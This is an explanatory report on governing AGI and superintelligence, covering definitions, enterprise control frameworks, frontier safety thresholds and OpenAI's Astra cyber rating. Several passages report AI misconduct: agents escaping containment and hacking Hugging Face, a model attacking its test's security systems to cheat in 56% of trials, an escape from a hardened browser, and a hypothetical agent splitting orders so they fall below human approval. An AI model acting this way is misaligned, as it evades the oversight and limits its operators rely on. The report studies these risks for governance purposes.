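# Scaling AI Governance to AGI and Superintelligence: Containment and Civilizational Governance

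## AGI, superintelligence and the layers of AI governance

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and practices people use to decide which AI systems to build, who may use them and on what terms, and how to check compliance. It includes statutes and treaties, as well as a bank's internal review of a credit-scoring tool or an AI company's decision to hold back a model. Most of it developed around systems with known tasks. The people in charge could list a system's uses, test it on them, and appoint someone who understood the work well enough to notice a mistake.

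AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins. Each outperforms humans at its one task, and specialists call such single-task systems narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds the best humans and human institutions at nearly all of it. Today's large language models, which regulators often class as "general-purpose AI", fall between narrow AI and superintelligence. One model can draft a contract, write software and prove a theorem, but its abilities are uneven enough that people disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

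### Why a rule depends on the definition

The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* covers 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, and some differ enough that a law's effect would depend on which one it used. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities based on about a century of test results, to divide general intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system must score 100% to qualify as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Much stronger models have since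 replaced both, but it still matters that both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience and retain what was learned.

If a government required a licence for AGI, the definition of AGI would determine which systems needed one. A system without lasting memory could score no more than 90% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, so by their definition it would not need a licence, even if it did most of the economy's paid work better than people do. Under OpenAI's definition, the same system would need one. Conversely, a system could score 100% on the test and still do worse than engineers and tax lawyers at their own jobs, because the test excludes specialised professional know-how.

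Under a large contract, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Willison (2026), traces the clause's revisions. According to press reports he cites, the companies' 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. The companies may have had purely commercial reasons for the change, but OpenAI listed greater predictability among its benefits. A legislature that wrote AGI into a statute would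 also have difficulty deciding when it had been achieved, and would have less information about the systems than the companies had.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under psychometric definitions, definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, or Google DeepMind's graded ladder of capability. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts do not apply to the models of late 2026. The finding that the verdict depends on the definition still applies, because the evidence was the same for each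 definition.

Rival definitions of superintelligence have already reached the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September 2026, before it had a bill number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The act would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition covers AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that it covers some models already on sale. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, so developers would badly need to know whether the ban covered a model.

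A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal a year earlier, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines superintelligence more narrowly. A system qualifies only if it can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds humans across most domains, and may be able to alter its own functions in ways that could plausibly defeat human control. A very capable system with no prospect of altering itself would meet Sanders and Casar's definition but not this one.

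*From AGI to ASI*, by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a far higher bar for superintelligence than either bill. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time, whereas the paper's AGI only has to match a median human on most cognitive tasks. The Millennium Project, a network of futurists, reserves "superintelligence" for AGI that has become independent of humans and sets its own goals, rather than for AGI that passes a higher capability test. Under that definition, nobody could govern a superintelligence, because an AI that people still controlled would not be one, so the only policy left is prevention. Political usage is looser still. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September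 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

Lawmakers can avoid relying on terms such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" by regulating something they can measure, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. The testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, applies above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls the risk of this approach "governance misspecification", in which a law targets a proxy that stops tracking the lawmakers' original concern as the technology changes. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the initial threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. A threshold for training computation could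 instead become too high. By the estimates that Genewein and colleagues collect, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year, so an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to produce now could take far fewer within a year or two. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

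### What AI can do in December 2026

The results that Genewein and colleagues credit to AI systems include a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. AI also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user gain higher privileges, drafting patches as it went.

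AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an October securities filing, the company said Claude made over 90% of its code contributions. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely, but a company whose models lead research already has to decide who checks that research and how.

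Such abilities will also get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues treat a fourfold yearly fall in the computing cost of a fixed task as a conservative assumption. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Rules that work because only a few companies can afford frontier AI would then have to cover many more people, at least for today's frontier abilities.

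### Four layers of governance

AI governance happens at several layers at once, which differ in what they govern. The smallest layer is a single application inside an organisation. A hospital that buys an AI tool for reading scans governs its own use of that tool through enterprise controls: inventories of the AI it runs, risk ratings, access limits, reviews, monitoring and audits. These controls can be very detailed. For example, the June 2026 version of the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has 247 control objectives across 18 security domains (Virtualization Review, *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, 2026). But the hospital did not train the underlying model and usually cannot inspect it.

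The developer controls the model by choosing its training data, testing it for dangerous abilities, guarding the files that contain it, and deciding whether to release it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have written safety frameworks for these decisions. A mistake at this layer spreads much further than a mistake in one hospital because it reaches every customer.

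States govern the developers and users who operate within their territory, but their rules for general-purpose AI are still thin in places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 52 definitions of such AI across seventeen jurisdictions, yet 58% of the instruments in the sample apply provisions to it without defining it. Only five of the twenty binding instruments include a definition. The European Union and South Korea each attach a numerical threshold to their definitions, but the EU's is lower. A model that falls between the two, possibly built by a developer based in neither jurisdiction, counts as a systemic risk in the EU but is outside Korea's category.

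The widest layer of governance is international, where states make binding commitments to one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in capability while keeping current, safe applications available. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* proposes more conventional measures: a UN General Assembly session on AGI, an early-warning observatory, a certification system, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. Much of the difficulty lies in getting states to accept these proposals and checking that they comply.

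Each layer depends on the ones outside it. The hospital has to trust the developer's tests. A developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers to a rival that does not, unless the law holds both to the same standard, and a state that imposes such a standard has the same worry about other states. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that this worry leads some people, including some in the technology industry, to object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. So the more serious the possible harm, the more the question of control tends to move to the outer layers.

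### Containment and civilizational governance

"Containment" has two meanings in this field, and they require different institutions. Most engineers and journalists use it to mean confining an AI system. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents "escaped containment" during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls for "containment protocols" in this sense, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* includes containment and limits on autonomy in a planned set of auditable controls.

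Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, popularized the word "containment" for restraining a technology. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) defines it as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down technologies at any stage of their development or deployment, which can include stopping a technology from spreading. Suleyman also uses the word in its narrower sense. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, and the trade publication Cloud Wars quotes him calling for "provable, robust containment and alignment" alongside it. Alignment is the effort to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. He told Bloomberg that both containment and alignment were "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management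 Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

It is safer to reserve "containment" for keeping an AI system's actions and effects within set boundaries, with the power to stop the system, and to use "limiting development" for restrictions on building new systems. Either can succeed without the other. A laboratory could contain its own model perfectly without stopping a competitor from building a more dangerous one. A treaty that stopped all new training runs could still leave existing models poorly contained.

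"Civilizational governance" is a much looser term, with no standard definition and little scholarly use. The EA Crux Project, a reference website, applies it to humanity's collective capacity to make decisions, coordinate action and establish rules across societies, a definition broad enough to include almost every parliament and international body. In discussions of superintelligence, the phrase refers more narrowly to arrangements by which humanity as a whole would decide whether to build superintelligence, how fast, and under whose authority. This would include verification and enforcement, as well as the question of who has the standing to make a choice that affects everyone and that later generations might be unable to reverse.

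### Controls sized to bounded systems

Existing AI governance may not work for AGI or superintelligence because its controls are designed for bounded systems. Rating a system's risk requires a list of its uses, which nobody can write for a general system. Human approval works only if actions arrive one at a time and the reviewer can tell good ones from bad, but an autonomous agent with a broad objective chooses its own intermediate steps, most of which nobody sees. Incident plans allow time for people to meet, argue and decide. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system can run faster with more computing power, and that operators can copy it with its memory intact and pass what one copy learns to all the others. A fault may therefore spread to thousands of places before people can meet. The gap between what a system can do and what its overseers can do or assess, often called capability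 asymmetry, makes these problems worse because it simultaneously weakens every control that depends on human judgement. Some controls depend on judgement much less. For example, a system without a database password cannot simply log in, whether or not anyone understands its reasoning, though a capable enough system may find another way to the data.

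## Enterprise controls and the assumptions they rest on

A company that uses AI usually governs it in a repeating cycle. It lists its AI systems, rates the risk of each, adds controls, has people review the work, monitors the systems in use, audits the whole arrangement and deals with problems. Most of the detail comes from four documents: a voluntary American framework, an international standard, a European law and an industry catalogue of controls.

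The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework's central part, also published separately as *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists 72 outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each organisation decides how to achieve them. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an AI "management system", meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard.

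The EU AI Act sorts AI into risk tiers. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media, and leaves most other uses alone. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is the most concrete of the four documents. It now has 247 control objectives, up from 243 when *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) announced it.

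Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) and moved the start date for listed uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The transparency rules had an earlier deadline. Providers of generative systems already on the market had to mark their output in machine-readable form by 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

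The table shows what each document contributes. The ISO column follows a crosswalk that NIST made from the standard's final draft.

| Step | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A mechanism for listing AI systems | Records of data, tools, computing and staff | No general duty | Identify the systems to protect |
| Risk classification | Purposes, settings, risk tolerance | Risk and impact assessments | Tiers that depend on intended purpose | Select controls by role and system |
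| Controls | Planned responses to the main risks | Risk treatment | Requirements for high-risk systems | 247 control objectives, with guidelines |
| Human review | Documented oversight processes | Roles, competence, design processes | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Human oversight as a mark of a trustworthy service |
| Monitoring | Monitoring in production | Performance monitoring, event logs | Logging and monitoring of high-risk systems | Links to security operations |
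| Audit | Assessors from outside the development team | Internal audits, certification | Conformity assessment before sale | Independent assessments, 320 questions |
| Incidents | Response, recovery, deactivation | Communication of incidents | Reports of serious incidents to regulators | Tests of incident response |

The four documents overlap less than the table suggests. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, compared the 247 controls with the other documents. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of them and has no counterpart for 5. The EU Act fully covers 50 and has no counterpart for 85, while the NIST framework and its companion profile for generative AI fully cover 18 and have no counterpart for 110. Bregkou considers the NIST gaps intentional, because the agency leaves matters such as data-centre security to its other publications. A company that followed only the NIST framework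 would know what results to aim for but would need to find many of the safeguards elsewhere.

### A purchasing agent goes through the cycle

Suppose a manufacturer buys an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to reorder packaging and office supplies. The agent reads the stock database and orders from forty approved suppliers. A human buyer has to approve any order above $2,000.

The inventory entry is short and lists the agent's owner, its vendor, the underlying model and the data it uses. Classification is also easy, because someone can state the agent's purpose, buying cardboard, in a sentence. That purpose is not on the EU's high-risk list. NIST wants organisations to document a system's intended purposes, users and settings, and to use that information in deciding whether to deploy it. The company must also settle its risk tolerance, which NIST defines as its readiness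 to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. The agent might waste a month's supplies budget, and the finance director can judge whether the savings justify that risk.

The manufacturer can turn to the matrix for controls, which it divides among model providers, cloud providers, application providers, the firms that connect these services, and customers. The manufacturer is a customer, so others are mainly responsible for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The manufacturer's own controls are simple. The agent can use only the stock database and the ordering system, and the bank enforces a monthly spending cap.

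The buyer reviews about ten large orders a day and knows what boxes cost. Monitoring software compares each week's orders with last year's. An auditor samples fifty orders, checks that the right person approved the large ones, and looks at whether the company fixed the problems from the last audit. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* reproduces the matrix's list of controls, which includes one for fixing such problems, called "Remediation". When the agent orders 5,000 boxes instead of 500, the buyer cancels the order, suspends the agent and reports the fault to the vendor, and a refund repairs most of the damage.

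### The same agent with general tools

The company then upgrades the agent with a web browser, an email account and the ability to run code, but keeps its name in the inventory the same. The agent's new task is to keep the whole plant supplied at the lowest cost for a quarter, and it is allowed to start other agents to help.

That entry now describes very little. On a busy day the agent might start sixty helpers, some of which finish within minutes, so a list that staff update monthly would miss nearly all of them. The company could keep an automatic register of every helper's login and permissions. This would be useful, but it would show only what the helpers can reach, not what they are doing or why.

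Classification fails more completely, because nobody can list the agent's uses in advance. To cut costs, the agent might renegotiate a contract, write a program to collect competitors' prices, or screen applicants for temporary warehouse work. Screening applicants is a high-risk use under the EU Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly address this problem. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, documentation and marketing. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that connected systems count as one when each system's output influences decisions, so the agent and its helpers could count as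 a single system.

Under the same draft, however, reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose. A vendor could rule out recruitment in all its documents and stay outside the high-risk tier, even if the agent later started screening applicants. The Act can transfer the vendor's duties to a customer who repurposes a system, but here no person decided to repurpose it.

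Access limits remain more effective, because the agent still has no password for the payroll system. But security teams normally set such limits by "least privilege", which gives a system only the access its task requires, and a task this open-ended could require almost anything. The approval rule is even weaker. If the plant urgently needs $30,000 of pallets, the agent might divide the purchase among twenty helpers, each spending $1,500, and the buyer would never see it. The agent may split the order simply because that is the quickest way to get the pallets, without intending to avoid the buyer. The bank's cap on total spending would still work, because it applies however the agent divides its orders.

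When the buyer does see something, it may be a forty-page supply contract that the agent reached after thousands of steps. Approving it means trusting work that nobody watched, even before the agent becomes better at the job than the buyer. Adding an approver also doesn't reduce a company's legal duties. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

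When classification fails, monitoring suffers too. Eight of the thirteen outcomes in NIST's main group of measurements, including those on safety, security, privacy and fairness, refer back to what the organisation identified in the "map" function, where it documents purposes and context. A company that could not map the agent's uses does not know what to measure, and it cannot use last year's orders to judge what is normal. Other outcomes in the framework call for tracking unanticipated risks and for considering how to track risks that current techniques cannot easily measure, but they do not provide a method.

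Evidence from much simpler systems suggests that audits will work poorly too. *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* (2026) draws on the pilots of SHAPES, a European project on technology for healthcare and ageing. Teams there assessed their AI with ALTAI, a voluntary checklist from a European Commission expert group. The systems kept changing after they were assessed. Results were difficult to compare because they depended heavily on each team's expertise and incentives, and the checklist did not capture risks from links to outside data and older software well. The paper reinterprets earlier reports from the pilots and does not count how often these problems occurred. Still, the upgraded purchasing agent could reorganise its helpers in an afternoon, and an auditor's sample from last month would then be out of date.

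Finally, suspending the agent may not end an incident, because its helpers may keep working. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA address this kind of event in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. One example is unauthorised financial transactions. They recommend single-use computing infrastructure, restricted communication between agents, and mechanisms to block or terminate agents quickly. These practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though the agencies write that they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

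### Assumptions behind the cycle

The cycle suited the original agent because the company knew what the agent was for and could reverse most of its mistakes. Any harm affected only the company and the businesses it dealt with. The agent also worked slowly enough for people to check it, and it did not work against its controls. The upgrade puts all five assumptions in doubt.

The assumption about who suffers the harm is the easiest to overlook, because the frameworks do mention society. NIST includes harm to communities and the planet, and advises organisations to stop building and using a system that poses catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks well enough. But NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance and leaves each organisation to judge whether a risk is that serious. That is reasonable when the organisation suffers most of the harm from its mistakes.

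Suppose three thousand companies use the same purchasing agent, and a rumour of a shortage leads all of them to order the same water-treatment chemical on the same morning. Every order is within its limit and every company's controls work as intended, yet a city's water utility cannot buy any. No company would find this risk by examining its own agent, and none could repair the harm alone. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the October guidance for leaving victims exposed, although one of the guidance's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties.

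Because most purchasing contracts allow returns, it is also easy to overlook the assumption that mistakes can be reversed. That assumption fails if a helper emails a supplier's confidential designs to the wrong company, since no refund can undo the harm. At a company that holds the model's weights, an agent might copy them elsewhere, and nobody could be sure of finding every copy. NIST, NSA and CISA advise paying particular attention to the channels through which weights could be copied out.

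NIST's framework includes real-time monitoring and response times among its safety metrics, but it lets each organisation decide how often to hold reviews. A risk committee that meets every quarter would not discuss the upgraded agent until after it had finished its task.

The frameworks do cover hostile behaviour, but mostly by outsiders. Catteddu lists nine categories of threat for the matrix, such as data poisoning, model theft and denial of service. In most of them, someone attacks the AI system or the system breaks down. NIST, NSA and CISA instead treat the AI system as the source of the trouble in a control incident. They advise organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". So if an agent has stayed within a spending limit for a year without ever testing it, the company has learned little about whether the limit would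 hold against an agent that did.

### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The Cloud Security Alliance is trying to extend its method to these harder cases. The CSAI Foundation, a nonprofit linked to the Alliance, began work on the *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, an addition to the AI Controls Matrix, in June 2026, according to the project page. Coefficient Giving is the founding funder. The foundation has gathered specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security to write controls against failures that could cause catastrophic or existential harm. Pilot audits of real systems and organisations are supposed to show whether auditors can check the controls and whether the controls are meaningful.

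When it announced the project, the Cloud Security Alliance argued that many existing controls are too abstract to validate, too static to capture what a system does while running, and too narrow for systemic failures. It proposes testing controls in operation. Auditors would try to bypass human approval and check whether limits on an agent's actions stop it from escalating and whether kill switches and rollback work under pressure. In a hypothetical example, a control might require an agent and all its helpers to stop within sixty seconds of the order.

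An auditor could test the stop by triggering it after the purchasing agent has started sixty helpers and timing how long the last one keeps running. The result would be much better evidence than a promise in a policy document that the company can stop its agents. It would not show how much damage the helpers could do in the sixty seconds, or whether a more capable agent would have prepared for the stop.

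Under the Cloud Security Alliance's schedule, the group should be writing its test protocols now, in late 2026. Pilots with AI labs, cloud providers and other companies will run from January to June 2027, and the project is due to end in December 2027. Until then there is no evidence about how well the controls work. Frontier models may have changed several times by the end of the project, so the Annex will stay useful longer if it specifies how to repeat a test than if it records which systems passed.

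### How far auditable controls can go

The SHAPES pilots give good reason to build on this kind of control. The checklist led teams to write down responsibilities and oversight arrangements that had often been implicit. *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* reports that their best overall result was for transparency and their worst was for technical robustness and safety. A questionnaire can get people to document their work but cannot produce the test results that would show a system is safe. The paper therefore proposes keeping self-assessment as a starting point and adding evidence requirements, continuous monitoring, independent review and coordination between organisations.

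Ordinary security practice applies to advanced agents better than one might expect. Much of what NIST, NSA and CISA recommend would be familiar to any security team, including minimal access, a short list of permitted network connections, drills and a tested means of shutdown. A company needs to know which agents can use its bank account before it can control more capable ones.

The case against relying on these controls is that one organisation can know and pay for only so much. A company worth $50 million cannot pay for $50 billion of harm. If it goes bankrupt, its owners lose about the same amount whether it caused $50 million of harm or $50 billion, so the additional harm gives them little financial reason to spend more on prevention, and an audit does not change that. Companies also see only part of the risk. NIST points out that developers often do not know how customers may use a system,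 and that developers may not disclose how they measured its risks. It is also unsettled who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the roles of developers, deployers and users as future work. Because the Annex is voluntary, the most careless companies are probably the least likely to volunteer for a pilot audit.

Access limits, logs and stop mechanisms remain as useful as before, but these objections count against letting each organisation use its own risk tolerance to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. If the manufacturer concludes that its purchasing agent is too dangerous, it can switch the agent off, but the other 2,999 companies can keep using theirs. The developer of the underlying model is much better placed to change it for all of them, or to decide not to release it.

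## Capability thresholds at the companies that build the models

Most large frontier developers have published rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks, for when they would change or withhold a model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies.

The frameworks follow an if-then design. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes a capability threshold, the level at which that ability would require stronger safeguards. The company tests its models at set times and tries to draw out the most they can do, since a determined attacker would do the same. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add the safeguards. If they are not ready, it must withhold the model or stop developing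 it.

This design avoids one problem the manufacturer had with its purchasing agent. Nobody can list every use of a general model, but testers can check whether it can do any of a few very dangerous things. The company can also commit to expensive precautions before it knows which product they will delay.

Tests have to show whether a model has crossed the threshold, and this is getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

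### The highest thresholds and what follows from them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The table gives some of the highest thresholds in each. A "zero-day exploit" is a way to attack software through a flaw its maker does not yet know about.

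| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | What the company then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical AI development, finish ambitious security projects, assess alignment, publish Risk Reports with outside review |
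| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend existing protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well as before release |
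| OpenAI: Critical, self-improvement | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same |
| Google DeepMind: automated research | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at comparable cost | Review the safety argument before release and before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as Winsome Marketing quotes it | Review the safety argument before release |

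All three companies have a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic explains that a model that sped up AI progress could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. It defines doubled progress as two years of normal gains in one year. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain, doubling the pace would require about an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic clarified in July that AI tools that only offset a slowdown elsewhere would not count. AI could therefore do most of a company's research without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress stayed steady and the models could not replace the whole research staff.

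The companies also differ in how firmly they commit to stopping. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if it was well below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including the best-resourced states and the developer's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, because it reasons that if one careful company paused and the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

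Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong safety argument. Neither commitment would apply if Anthropic and two competitors were all about to build models that can automate AI research, and one competitor's security was too poor to support a strong safety argument. Under the policy, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the decision.

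OpenAI's framework is firmer on paper, directing the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends these safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it every year. The law does not set the capability thresholds. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

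Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act gives a regulator more power. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most providers show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, but must justify those decisions in a report to the Commission. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to reviewing the reports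 for its most capable models at least every six months.

The best-known frameworks may not be the ones with legal force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets California's SB 53 and the EU code. It says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If either company broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary framework, a regulator might have little to enforce, though SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which may deter the worst cases.

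### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's cyber threshold had its first serious test in August 2026. After a few days of testing an unreleased model, Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It announced this the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Some training and testing continued under the stricter rules. OpenAI had not yet judged Astra to be Critical, so it is unclear whether its rule on halting development applied.

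On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took over the computer running the browser.

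OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and misbehavior by Astra itself. When tested with attempts to trick models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated classifiers and other safeguards were meant to catch the requests it didn't refuse. OpenAI also gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

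OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. At first only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed a major product, paid for more monitoring and restricted a feature that customers wanted. But it worked out much of what Critical safeguards should involve only after it had a model that might need them, and then judged for itself that they were good enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the 2025 version thought the Critical cyber level sounded "extremely high". A model reached it within seventeen months, which suggests that companies should write the safeguards for their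 highest levels well before they expect to need them.

### A biology threshold is harder to test

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training.

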